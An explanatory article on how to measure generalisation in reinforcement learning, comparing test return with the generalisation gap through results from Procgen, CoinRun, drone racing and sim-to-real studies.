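# Generalisation gap or test return: how to measure generalisation in reinforcement learning, and the case for problem-specific benchmarks

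## What it means for a reinforcement learning agent to generalise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trying actions, collecting numerical rewards and adjusting itself to collect more. It is not given the correct action for each situation, whereas a program in supervised learning studies examples that come with the right answers. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs to play Go and Atari games and to control robots. A program that does well in the situations it trained in may still fail in slightly different ones, and it generalises if it does well in those too.

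Researchers mostly judge an agent's generalisation by its test return, which is its score in new situations, and its generalisation gap, which is its score in the training situations minus its test return. The two measures can rank the same two agents in opposite orders.

### Agents, rewards and returns

The learning program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called its environment. At each time step, the environment is in some state, such as the position of everything in a video game level. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness, and the agent receives a reward, which may be zero. A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of the set of states, the set of actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state, the rewards and the probabilities of the starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on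 the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

An episode is one run from start to finish, such as one attempt at a level. The agent's return is the total reward it collects in an episode, which in an Atari game is the score. Many algorithms give later rewards slightly less weight during learning, but researchers usually report the unweighted total.

An agent's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to pick actions. In current work the policy is usually a neural network that takes in the screen image and outputs a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the network's weights to increase the policy's return. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used for most of the results below, limits how much each update can change the policy. Because both the policy and the environment can involve chance, researchers are interested in the expected return, which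 they estimate by averaging over many episodes.

### Why a training score can hide memorisation

For years, researchers usually tested an agent in the same environment it had trained in, where it can score well by memorising moves. This is possible in the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games that was long the field's standard test. The original console had no source of randomness, so each game starts in the same state, and the same sequence of joystick moves always has the same result. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) exploited this with an algorithm called the Brute, which records the sequences of moves it has tried, replays the best one so far, and occasionally makes a random move to look for something better.

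In the game Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN, a well-known method that trains a neural network to play from the screen. The researchers then added noise to the environment, so that at each step there was a 25% chance that it would repeat the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. DQN's average fell slightly, to 3,123, while the Brute's fell to 308. Without the noise, the Brute's Asterix score had looked like skill, although even then DQN beat it in three of the five games tested.

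Adding a little noise can reveal that an agent is blindly replaying moves, but not that it has learned only the particular levels it was trained on. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, tested for this with Procgen, their suite of 16 video games with algorithmically generated levels. They trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels. Every episode began at level one, success led to the next level, and failure ended the episode. In most of the games the agents became competent at the first several levels, which gave what the researchers call an "illusion of meaningful progress". Testing the same agents on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

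*Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) compared several algorithms on simulated control tasks and found that the one with the best training return was the wrong choice when the aim was to do well under new conditions.

### A family of environments

To discuss new environments, we need a way to describe many related environments at once. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduced one. In one of the paper's examples, a diabetes patient's age and sex affect how their blood sugar behaves, but stay fixed while a doctor follows them. The paper calls such a fixed fact, or set of facts, the context. A contextual MDP is a family of MDPs, one for each context, that share the same states and actions.

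Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a slightly different version, which they take from Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. There the context is a part of the state that can never change within an episode. The parts of the definition are:

- a set C of contexts, and a distribution p(c) that gives the probability of each context c;
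- a set of underlying states and a set of actions;
- a reward function, transition probabilities and starting-state probabilities, all of which may depend on c;
- an observation function, which turns the state and the context into what the agent sees.

Fixing the context c gives one ordinary MDP, M_c. Everything about this MDP except the available actions can depend on c. In a simulated robot, c might be a friction coefficient, and in a driving task it might cover the weather, the city and the destination. The definition does not specify whether the agent can see the context.

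In Procgen, the context is a random seed, an integer from which the generator builds one level. Each game is its own contextual MDP. In Heist, the agent must find coloured keys in a maze, open the matching locks and steal a gem. The seed determines the shape of the maze and the positions of the keys and locks. The agent sees only a 64 by 64 pixel image, not the seed.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that generalising from a limited set of training levels is a partially observed problem, even if the agent can see the entire state of every level. The training levels leave the agent uncertain which of several possible environments it is in. Many policies fit 200 levels equally well but lead to different actions in the next one, so the agent lacks information it needs to act well.

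### The zero-shot rule and the Procgen protocol

A test of generalisation needs two sets of contexts, C_train and C_test. M|C_train is the contextual MDP M restricted to the training contexts, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one, and M|C_test is the equivalent for the test contexts. The agent may interact with M|C_train for a fixed number of steps or episodes, and researchers then measure its return on M|C_test. Kirk and colleagues call this problem zero-shot policy transfer, where "zero-shot" means that the agent gets no training on M|C_test.

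The zero-shot rule is stricter than the rules in neighbouring fields. Transfer learning and meta-reinforcement learning also change the environment between training and testing, but, according to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they typically give the agent several episodes in the new context to adjust. An earlier benchmark built on the Sonic the Hedgehog games allowed a million steps of extra training on the test levels. The zero-shot rule allows adaptation only within an episode. A policy with a memory can detect halfway through an episode that the floor is slippery and change how it moves, but it must not carry that information into another episode.

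Kirk and colleagues argue that a policy must work reasonably well as soon as it is deployed, because current algorithms are often too unsafe, or need too much experience, to learn from scratch in the real world. They add that where experts have to verify a policy before use, they would have to verify it again after every update.

The standard protocol for Procgen has an easy and a hard setting. In the easy setting, researchers train an agent on 200 levels of a game for 25 million steps; in the hard setting, they use 500 levels and 200 million steps. In both, they test the agent on the full distribution of levels, which the generator builds from freshly sampled seeds. This distribution includes the training levels, but they are a tiny share of it, and many researchers leave them out. For example, *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value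 Dynamics* (2026) uses seeds 0 to 199 for training and unlimited levels from seed 200 onwards for testing.

### Two numbers and the identity between them

For any contextual MDP M, let R(π, M) be the expected return of policy π when the context is random too:

R(π, M) = E_{c∼p(c)} [ expected return of π in M_c ]

An agent's expected return is its average return over many episodes, each played in a separately drawn context. The test return is this average over the test contexts.

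J(π) = R(π, M|C_test)

In zero-shot policy transfer, the algorithm's objective is to maximise return in the test contexts. The generalisation gap is the drop in return from the training contexts to the test contexts.

GenGap(π) = R(π, M|C_train) − R(π, M|C_test)

Readers who know the gap from supervised learning will notice that the terms have changed places. There the usual measure of performance is a loss, a penalty for wrong predictions, and lower is better. For a model φ with loss L the gap is

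GenGap(φ) = E_test[L] − E_train[L]

A supervised model that has memorised its training data has a higher loss on the test data, so its generalisation gap, test loss minus training loss, is positive. In reinforcement learning the order is reversed, to training return minus test return, because an agent that has memorised its training levels has a lower return on the test levels. A positive gap therefore still means worse performance on new material.

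Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained agents on 200 levels of Heist for 25 million steps and tested them on 100 others. The mean return was 6.94 on the training levels and 3.00 on the test levels, so J is 3.00 and the gap is 3.94. Since Heist gives a reward of 10 for completing a level and nothing otherwise, the agents completed about 69% of the training levels and 30% of the test levels.

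Rearranging the definition of the gap gives

test return = training return − generalisation gap

Test return equals training return minus the generalisation gap by definition, for every policy and every choice of contexts. Kirk and colleagues list three ways to raise test return: raise the training return while the gap stays the same, shrink the gap while the training return stays the same, or do some of each. Most reinforcement learning research focuses on raising training return, usually without mentioning the gap, which assumes that the gap will not change. Research on generalisation mostly focuses on shrinking the gap.

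The identity also shows how much of an improvement comes from each of the two routes. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) compares a small three-layer network, Nature-CNN, with a deeper one, IMPALA-CNN, on training sets of different sizes. The test bed is CoinRun, a platform game that later became part of Procgen, in which the agent must reach a coin at the far end of the level. The figures below are percentages of levels solved, and the gaps follow by subtraction.

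| Network | Training levels | Training score | Test score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature-CNN | 500 | 97.85 | 70.54 | 27.31 |
| IMPALA-CNN | 500 | 99.16 | 80.25 | 18.91 |
| Nature-CNN | 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 1.66 |
| IMPALA-CNN | 16,000 | 98.04 | 97.77 | 0.27 |

The deeper network raises the test score by about ten points in both cases, 9.71 with 500 training levels and 10.19 with 16,000. With 500 levels, 8.40 of the 9.71 points come from a smaller gap between training and test scores, because both networks already solve nearly every training level. With 16,000 levels, the gap has almost closed for both networks, and 8.80 of the 10.19 points come from better training performance. Someone who looked only at the gap would therefore see a large improvement with 500 levels and a very small one with 16,000.

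The training return and the gap can change together, so assuming that the gap will stay constant can be badly wrong. Keshari also evaluated Heist agents after 8 million steps. Their training return was 4.42 and their test return 2.88, a gap of 1.54. In the 25-million-step runs, the training return was 2.52 higher but the gap was 2.40 wider, so the test return rose by only about 0.12. (The longer runs also used more parallel copies of the game, so length was not the only difference.) Conversely, a method that makes memorising harder may lower the training return and still raise the test return, provided the gap shrinks by more than the training return falls.

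The generalisation gap can be slightly negative. When the deeper network trained on an unlimited supply of CoinRun levels, it solved 98.11% of levels in training and 98.29% in testing. It had no fixed set of levels to memorise, so the two scores should agree, and the difference is well within the variation between runs.

### Same distribution or a shifted one

None of these formulas restricts how C_test relates to C_train, but the meaning of the gap depends heavily on that relationship. If the two sets are identical, the gap is zero by definition, so the old practice of testing in the training environment could never detect a gap.

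In Procgen, the same generator produces the training and test levels, which differ only in their random seeds. The gap between training and test return therefore measures how far the agent has overfitted, as Cobbe and colleagues say of CoinRun. An overfitted agent has learned things that are true only of its training levels.

In many practical problems, the agent is trained on one distribution of environments and used in another. An engineer may train a robot's policy in simulation and then run it on a physical robot with stiffer joints and noisier sensors, which no number of extra simulated episodes will include. Zhao and colleagues call such a change domain shift and distinguish it from overfitting within one distribution. Their examples include a different robot mass, a different camera and a worn motor. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*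 (2025) expresses the same idea as two separate distributions over contexts, p_train(c) and p_eval(c), where a context sets physical properties such as gravity or friction and the reward function stays the same. Procgen's seeds offer no direct way to build such a test, because a researcher cannot use them to change one chosen feature and leave the rest alone.

Under a shift the gap mixes two things together. Suppose one also measures the agent on fresh contexts from the training distribution. Then

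gap = (training return − return on fresh contexts) + (return on fresh contexts − return on shifted contexts)

The part in the first pair of brackets is overfitting, and the rest is the drop in score caused by the shift. That drop can be negative, because the shifted contexts may be easier. For example, an agent might score 9 on its training contexts, 7 on fresh contexts of the same kind, and 9 on a shifted set where the obstacles move more slowly. Its gap on the shifted test is zero, even though it has overfitted to its training contexts.

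## Judging by test return

The agent in the last example scored 9 on the shifted test. Someone who needs an agent for levels of exactly that kind can choose by this score alone, without asking how much the agent has overfitted. The basic case for test return is that people want it to be high, and that it is the stated objective of zero-shot policy transfer.

Kirk and colleagues note that supervised learning researchers treat generalisation performance and test performance as the same thing, because a model has to generalise to do well on inputs it has never seen. Some reinforcement learning researchers do the same. In *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization*, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2020) trained agents on blends of screen images from different levels and measured generalisation by the agents' zero-shot return on test levels.

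Lowering an agent's training return can shrink the generalisation gap without improving its test return. Suppose an agent scores 9 in training and 6 in testing, and a change to the algorithm lowers the training return to 7 without affecting the test return. The gap shrinks from 3 to 1, but a researcher who judges by test return will correctly see no improvement.

### What a high test return leaves open

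Kirk and colleagues accept that final performance is a good measure when the evaluation tasks are close to the tasks a model will eventually face, but they object that reinforcement learning benchmarks are often very unlike those tasks. A program that steals gems in Heist has no practical use, but researchers report Heist scores as evidence about an algorithm, which somebody else may then use to train a warehouse robot. Test return measures how one trained policy performs on one family of levels. That is far from showing that the algorithm generalises well, especially since rankings can change with tuning.

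Test return also combines how well an agent learned with how well its learning transfers. Take two invented agents in a game with a maximum return of 10:

| Agent | Training return | Test return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.5 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| B | 6.2 | 6.0 | 0.2 |

Agent A has nearly mastered its training levels but loses more than a third of its return on new ones. Agent B's return is mediocre on both. More training levels would probably help A, while B may need longer training or a larger network. Keshari compared shorter and longer Heist runs, and their results came close to this pattern.

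A and B should both score about 6 on levels like the test levels, so either will do if the agent will only be used there. The difference between them matters to a researcher deciding what to fix, and to anyone who plans to use the agent somewhere else. Kirk and colleagues put test performance first and suggest the gap as a tie-breaker in such cases.

### Putting different games on one scale

Researchers usually want one score for a whole benchmark, but raw returns are hard to combine because each game has its own scale. In Procgen's easy setting, a perfect CoinRun agent scores 10 and an excellent agent in the shooting game StarPilot scores about 64, so a plain average of the two would mostly measure skill at StarPilot.

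Cobbe and colleagues therefore rescale each game's return R before averaging:

normalised return = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R_min and R_max are fixed constants for each game and difficulty setting, chosen so that nearly all normalised returns fall between 0 and 1. To find R_min, the researchers trained a policy with its observations masked and recorded its score. This differs from the random floor, the score of a policy that picks actions at random, because a blind policy can still learn that some actions yield more reward than others. For 11 of the 16 games, R_max is the highest possible return. For three more, the researchers averaged the best achievable reward over many generated levels. In StarPilot and FruitBot, where the practical maximum is not obvious, they used the score of a PPO agent after 8 billion steps of training, 40 times the usual number in the hard setting.

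| Game | Easy R_min | Easy R_max | Hard R_min | Hard R_max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| StarPilot | 2.5 | 64 | 1.5 | 35 |
| Heist | 3.5 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| FruitBot | −1.5 | 32.4 | 5 | 27.2 |

The choice of constants can change which agent ranks higher across games, but not within a single game, where every score goes through the same linear formula. Suppose that in the easy setting, agent C scores 8 in CoinRun and 40 in StarPilot, while agent D scores 7 and 50. With Procgen's constants, C gets (8 − 5)/5 = 0.60 and (40 − 2.5)/61.5 = 0.61, while D gets 0.40 and 0.77.

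| How the two games are averaged | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Raw returns | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Procgen's constants | 0.605 | 0.586 |
| Procgen's constants, but with CoinRun's minimum set to 0 | 0.705 | 0.736 |

D wins on raw returns, C wins on normalised returns, and D wins again if CoinRun's minimum is 0 instead of 5. Subtracting one agent's mean from the other's shows why. For M games,

difference = (1/M) × Σ (R_C − R_D) / (R_max − R_min)

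R_min no longer appears in the numerator, so the constants affect the comparison only through each game's range. One extra point in CoinRun counts for 1/5, and one in StarPilot counts for 1/61.5, about a twelfth as much. Lowering CoinRun's minimum to 0 doubles its range and halves its influence.

The minimum also determines which score counts as having learned nothing. With the easy constants, the training return of 6.94 in Keshari's longer Heist runs becomes 0.53, but the test return of 3.00 becomes −0.08, slightly below what a blind policy achieves. By this standard, an agent that completes 30% of unseen levels has not learned anything general. Wang and colleagues left Heist and Maze out of their main comparison for a similar reason. They found that PPO agents did about as well as a random policy on both games in the hard setting.

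Other reference points can let a few games dominate the mean. Atari researchers commonly set 0 at a random agent's score and 1 at an average human's, so scores have no upper limit. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found two algorithms with normalised scores above 50 in the game James Bond. That one game adds more than 0.9 to a mean over 55 games, while human-level play in every game would give a mean of 1. Many Procgen papers have instead reported scores relative to PPO's. Agarwal and colleagues found that a few games then dominate the mean, and they recommend returning to Procgen's minimum and maximum scores.

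A normalised mean is still an estimate from a handful of training runs. Agarwal and colleagues compared published Procgen methods using ten runs per game. They calculated how likely each method was, on a randomly chosen game, to beat an earlier method it was supposed to improve on. For several of the claimed improvements, the probability was only 50 to 70%.

### A score for drone racing

Normalisation needs a sensible maximum for every task, and sometimes nobody can compute one. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, when they trained a single policy to race a drone through gates on unseen tracks. They write that there is no consensus on how to measure generalisation in reinforcement learning, and they reject three existing types of metric for their purpose.

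- Some metrics compare the agent with an optimal solution, which would take too much computation to find for a large number of tracks.
- Some record only success or failure, and so ignore how fast the drone flew.
- Some use reward directly, but the scale of the reward differs from track to track.

Some well-known metrics in robot navigation rely on an optimum. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) recommends success weighted by path length, which is 0 for a failed attempt and otherwise the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path the robot took. Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, replaced length with time because the shortest path is often not the fastest. They needed a special path-planning algorithm to estimate the fastest possible time for each attempt. They decided against averaging completion times because larger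 buildings take longer to cross, so the averages would not be comparable between datasets.

Green and colleagues keep the same structure and drop the optimum. Their performance-weighted success score for a policy π on a set of N test tracks is

S_pw(π) = (1/N) × Σ success(π, τ) × score(π, τ)

where the sum runs over the tracks τ. Success is 1 if the drone completes at least one lap without crashing, and 0 otherwise. The score is 1 divided by the fastest lap time. Other fields could substitute their own definitions of success and quality.

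The lap times that the paper gives for four tracks make a small example. It compares the new policy with Environment as Policy, an earlier method that adjusts the training tracks as the agent learns. (These are average simulated lap times, so the results only approximate the official score.)

| Track | New policy, lap in seconds | 1 / lap time | Earlier method, lap in seconds | 1 / lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
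| Figure8 | 2.940 | 0.340 | 4.746 | 0.211 |
| BigS | 4.514 | 0.222 | 7.513 | 0.133 |
| Kidney | 3.202 | 0.312 | 4.943 | 0.202 |
| SplitS | 5.140 | 0.195 | crash | 0 |
| Mean | | 0.267 | | 0.137 |

The full test used 40 unseen tracks with 25 simulated runs on each. The new policy scored 0.1652, the earlier method scored 0.0222, and policies trained on a single track scored 0.000325.

The new policy is clearly better, but it is harder to tell by how much. Green and colleagues also report success rates of 69.8% for the new policy and 2.4% for the earlier method. If the earlier method scored 0.0222 while succeeding in 2.4% of runs, its successful laps would have taken about 1.1 seconds, far less than any lap in the table. That score and success rate may come from different settings, since the researchers limited the earlier method's thrust to help it generalise. They also mention averaging scores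 over successful trials, so a track could count in full even if most runs on it crashed.

The formula also sets a fixed trade-off between speed and safety. A policy that finishes half the tracks with three-second laps gets the same score as one that finishes all of them with six-second laps. This is a strange trade-off for drone racing, where, as Green and colleagues point out, one crash often destroys the drone. Reporting success rate and lap time separately would avoid it.

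The score still has a problem of scale, because short tracks have short lap times and so carry more weight. For the new policy in the table, a crash on Figure8 would lower the score by 0.085, but a crash on SplitS would lower it by only 0.049. Green and colleagues offer the score only for comparing agents on the same tracks, and say it is not an absolute measure across different test sets. They designed it for test tracks from the same distribution as the training tracks, and have not yet characterised how their policy handles other families of tracks, moving gates or new obstacles.

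### When the test resembles deployment, and when it does not

If an agent will be deployed in contexts drawn from the same distribution as the test contexts, its test return directly estimates how well it will do, and the only uncertainty is sampling error. The more the deployment contexts differ from the test contexts, the less direct this evidence becomes, and someone has to check how well test return predicts performance in deployment.

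*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) tested whether scores in simulation predict scores on a real robot in indoor navigation. The team trained nine agents by reinforcement learning, scanned a laboratory room to make a simulated copy, and ran the agents in the copy and on a small wheeled robot in the room. They first used nearly the same simulator settings as a 2019 research competition. With these settings, almost every agent succeeded nearly every time in simulation, but success rates on the robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18, where 1 would mean that they rise together in a straight line. When the agents were ranked by success weighted by path length, nine of the 36 pairs changed order between simulation and reality. For example, one agent scored 0.69 in simulation and 0.44 on the robot, while another scored 0.64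 and 0.59.

Much of the trouble came from how the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, and the agents had learned to use this as a shortcut, whereas the real robot stopped on contact. With sliding turned off, the correlation for success rose to 0.844 and the number of reversed pairs fell to five. The researchers chose the new settings using the same nine agents and the same room, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. Still, even though the room's layout was the same in simulation and in reality, one wrong detail of the physics had made the simulated success rate almost useless for choosing an agent.

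More recent simulators are better, but unevenly. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three of them with a real robot arm on tabletop tasks. It tests five policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Such policies learn mostly from demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, but the question about testing is the same. The average rank correlation between simulation and reality was 0.40 for the worst simulator and 0.70 for the best, though these figures are rough because only five policies were ranked. The correlation also depended on what had changed between training and test. In the simulator VLA-Arena, the policies' ranking matched the real one exactly when instructions were reworded, but had zero correlation with it when lighting and image quality changed.

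## Judging by the gap between training and test

When no available test closely resembles deployment, test return is weak evidence of how well an agent will perform there. A researcher can instead measure how much the agent's return drops from training levels to test levels, and hope that an agent that loses little in one new setting will also lose little in another.

The generalisation gap is meant to measure transfer separately from success in training. Kirk and colleagues argue in its favour that if two agents have the same training return, the one with the smaller gap has carried over more of what it learned.

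The gap can also help predict how well an agent will do in deployment. Someone who trains an agent for a new task can measure its training return before its deployment return is known. If the algorithm's return has usually dropped little between training and test on other tasks, the training return is a reasonable guide to the deployment return.

Kirk and colleagues also see a use for methods that shrink the gap only by lowering the training return. A researcher might combine such a method with another that raises the training return, as long as the two do not interfere.

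### Preferring the agent with the lower test return

Suppose algorithm A has a higher test return than algorithm B but a much larger gap. Kirk and colleagues suggest that one may still prefer B in a new setting, because its return in deployment is less likely to differ much from its training return.

Some invented numbers show what this argument needs. Let A score 9 in training and 6 in test, and let B score 5.5 and 5, so that their gaps are 3 and 0.5. Suppose that deployment is a harsher version of the test and multiplies each gap by a factor k. Then

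A's return in deployment = 9 − 3k

B's return in deployment = 5.5 − 0.5k

B does better when 5.5 − 0.5k > 9 − 3k, which means k > 1.4.

| k | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as the test) | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 1.4 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 4.0 |

In general, the crossover is the difference in training return divided by the difference in gap. If B scored 4.5 in training and 4 in test, its gap would still be 0.5, but k would have to exceed 1.8 for B to be the better choice. The choice therefore depends on B's return as well as its gap.

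The calculation assumes that a harsher shift multiplies both gaps by the same factor. If the shift instead lowers both agents' returns by the same number of points, A stays one point ahead however harsh the shift is. The multiplying assumption is fairly plausible when the test already contains a mild form of the change, for example when the floor has 10% less friction in the test and 30% less in deployment. It is much less plausible for Procgen, where the gap measures only overfitting to particular levels. An agent that has memorised its mazes and one that has not may do equally badly on a slippery floor.

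### Small gaps that mean little

A policy that picks actions at random does about equally badly on all levels, so its gap is close to zero. Kirk and colleagues raise this objection to the measure themselves, and Keshari argues for interpreting every gap relative to a random policy's performance. A gap can also be small because the test is too similar to the training material. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gives this explanation for near-zero gaps in language models trained by reinforcement learning.

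The size of the gap also means little if the training and test levels differ in difficulty or available reward. If each training level has 10 coins and each test level has 20, an agent that collects 9 per level in training and 12 in test has a gap of −3, although its share of the coins falls from 90% to 60%. Kirk and colleagues note that in such cases the gap may still be useful for comparing algorithms, but its size may be uninformative.

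Normalising training and test returns separately can also make the gap misleading. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) reports each method's average training score relative to PPO's training score, and its average test score relative to PPO's test score. With PPO at 100, phasic policy gradient (PPG) scores 144.5 in training and 152.2 in test. Subtracting the test score from the training score would give PPG a gap of −7.7, even though its raw test return is lower than its raw training return in all 16 games.

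### CoinRun and the number of training levels

In 2018, Cobbe and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply. They trained each agent for 256 million steps and tested it over 10,000 episodes. The results for 500 and 16,000 levels appeared earlier, and some of the others are given here as percentages of levels solved.

| Training levels | Nature-CNN test score | Nature-CNN gap | IMPALA-CNN test score | IMPALA-CNN gap |
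|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.79 | 32.66 | 66.58 | 32.81 |
| 1,000 | 72.51 | 23.19 | 84.84 | 12.87 |
| 4,000 | 78.35 | 11.83 | 95.87 | 1.83 |
| 8,000 | 84.02 | 4.92 | 97.29 | 0.84 |

The deeper IMPALA-CNN has no advantage over the smaller network when both train on 100 levels. With 4,000 training levels, it barely overfits, while the smaller network still scores almost 12 points lower on new levels than on the training levels. Earlier studies of transfer had used far fewer levels than either network needed to generalise.

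Only part of the narrowing comes from better test performance. Between 500 and 16,000 levels, the smaller network's gap shrinks by 25.65 points, of which 17.04 come from a higher test score and 8.61 from a lower training score. Counting the whole change as progress would overstate the gain in test score by about half.

The number of training levels needed to close the gap also depends heavily on the game. In a maze game, the same deeper network, with memory added, still had a gap of 11.70 points after training on 16,000 mazes, and the gap disappeared only at around 128,000.

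In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant with several coins scattered over each level, test return kept rising with more training levels after the gap had closed. Agents trained on 25,600 levels scored 12.23 in training and 12.21 in test. Agents trained on unlimited levels scored 15.96 and 15.89. The gap was practically zero in both cases, but the test return was 30% higher with unlimited levels. Cobbe and colleagues think the wider range of levels worked as a curriculum, with easier levels teaching skills needed for harder ones.

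They also used CoinRun to try out several standard remedies for overfitting from supervised learning, with 500 training levels:

- L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights in the network;
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training;
- data augmentation, here by covering random rectangles of the screen with random colours;
- batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network.

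Dropout, L2 regularisation, augmentation and batch normalisation all helped, though dropout helped less than L2 regularisation. Making the agents act more randomly during training helped more than any of the four. Combining L2 regularisation, augmentation and batch normalisation was only slightly better than using the best of them alone, which suggests that they address much the same problem.

Researchers had rarely used these methods in reinforcement learning, presumably because they bring no visible benefit when an agent is tested in its training environment. Any separate set of test levels would have revealed the benefit, but measuring the gap also explained it by showing that the agents had been overfitting.

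### Small gaps with poor test returns

Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *How the Level Sampling Process Impacts Zero-Shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when researchers set out to shrink the gap. They start from an upper limit on it that earlier work had proved:

GenGap(π) ≤ √( (2D² / |L|) × MI(L, π) )

|L| is the number of training levels, and D is a constant chosen so that expected returns always lie between −D/2 and D/2. MI(L, π) is the mutual information between the policy and the identity of the levels, which measures how much the policy depends on recognising individual levels. An agent cannot have learned a separate strategy for each training level if it is unable to tell them apart. If the mutual information stays the same, quadrupling the number of levels halves the limit.

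The researchers trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game and compared several rules for choosing the next level to practise on. One rule chose levels at random. Another favoured levels where the agent was bad at predicting its own future return. A third was designed to reduce the mutual information directly. To estimate the mutual information, the researchers trained a simple classifier to identify the current level from the agent's internal representation of a single screen. Chance accuracy would be 0.5%. The classifier's accuracy was 49% with random choice, 34% with the prediction rule and 23% with the direct rule.

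The gaps came in the same order, so the direct rule had the smallest. But it harmed training performance more than it narrowed the gap, while the prediction rule slightly improved training performance and gave better test returns. The formula limits only the gap, not the test return. The researchers point out that destroying all the information in the training data would guarantee a gap of zero but leave the agent equally bad everywhere.

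Their next experiment used a grid world where the agent sees only nearby tiles and must find a goal. Moss tends to grow near the goal and lava tends to lie away from it, so a good agent follows the moss. The researchers compared agents trained only on 512 of these levels with agents whose training method also generated new ones, often choosing levels the agent found hard. Many generated levels did not follow the moss rule, so agents trained on them learned to solve a different task.

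These agents had small generalisation gaps and poor test returns, because they did badly on the original 512 levels too. They tended to do well on the levels they had actually practised on. Garcin and colleagues call this over-generalisation and propose a second gap to detect it:

OverGap(π) = Σ P(x) V(π, x) − (1/|X_train|) Σ V(π, x)

V(π, x) is the expected return of policy π in level x. The first sum runs over all the levels available for practice, including generated ones, and P(x) is the probability of practising on level x. The second sum runs over the original training levels, X_train. The over-generalisation gap is the agent's average return on the levels it practises on minus its average return on the original levels.

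Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on the levels it practises on, 0.30 on the original training levels and 0.28 on held-out levels. Its generalisation gap is only 0.02, but its over-generalisation gap is 0.50. The two gaps add up to the whole loss:

test return = return on practised levels − over-generalisation gap − generalisation gap

If the researchers had counted the practised levels as the training levels, the ordinary gap would have been 0.52 and revealed the problem. A reported gap therefore depends on which levels researchers count as training levels. The new measure also has the old weakness of giving a low score to an agent that does badly everywhere. One method trained its agents on levels with randomly placed tiles, far from the original distribution, and still had a low over-generalisation gap.

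This experiment also bears on the argument for preferring agent B. Garcin and colleagues tested their agents on harsher levels, some with a third as much moss, some that also had three times as much lava, and some with nine times the area. If small gaps gave protection, the agents with small gaps should have moved ahead on these levels, but they did not. The paper's own method, which generates levels similar to the original ones, came first. Agents trained only on the original levels came second, although their gaps were larger than those of most agents trained on generated levels. This is a direct case in which a small gap did not help under a harsher shift, though it comes from one small grid world with three training runs per method.

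### Ratios and decibels

A gap of 1 is large if the training return is 2 and small if it is 100. Aleksandrowicz and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2024), in *Metrics for Assessing Generalization of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Environments*, therefore propose dividing instead of subtracting:

ratio = test return / training return

decibels = 10 × log₁₀(ratio)

Agent A above, with a return of 9 in training and 6 in test, has a ratio of 0.67, or −1.8 decibels. Agent B has a ratio of 0.91, or −0.4 decibels. Losing half the training return gives about −3 decibels and losing nine-tenths gives −10, so large drops stand out. A ratio also makes it easy to state a requirement, such as that an agent must keep 95% of its training return.

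Unlike the gap, though, the ratio of test to training return depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. In Keshari's longer Heist runs, the return fell from 6.94 in training to 3.00 in test, a ratio of 0.43. Subtracting 3.5, Procgen's minimum for Heist, from both returns gives 3.44 and −0.50. The ratio is then −0.15, which has no logarithm, while the gap is still 3.94. Aleksandrowicz and Jaworek-Korjakowska write that "it is easier to generalize failure than success", and this oldest objection to the gap also applies to the ratio, because a random policy gets a ratio of about 1.

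They tried their measures on ten simulated control tasks with three algorithms: PPO, soft actor-critic (SAC) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). They trained each agent with one value of a physical property, such as the mass of a pole, and tested it with 20 values between 10% and 200% of the original.

Their published averages need to be read with care. In a task where the agent must catch a ball in a cup, PPO has an average ratio of 0.20, a loss of four-fifths of the reference return, but an average of +0.07 decibels, which indicates no loss. An average of logarithms cannot exceed the logarithm of the average, which here is about −7 decibels, so the two figures cannot come from the same set of episodes. The authors report numerical trouble with near-zero returns in this task, and leaving out the failed episodes would explain the difference.

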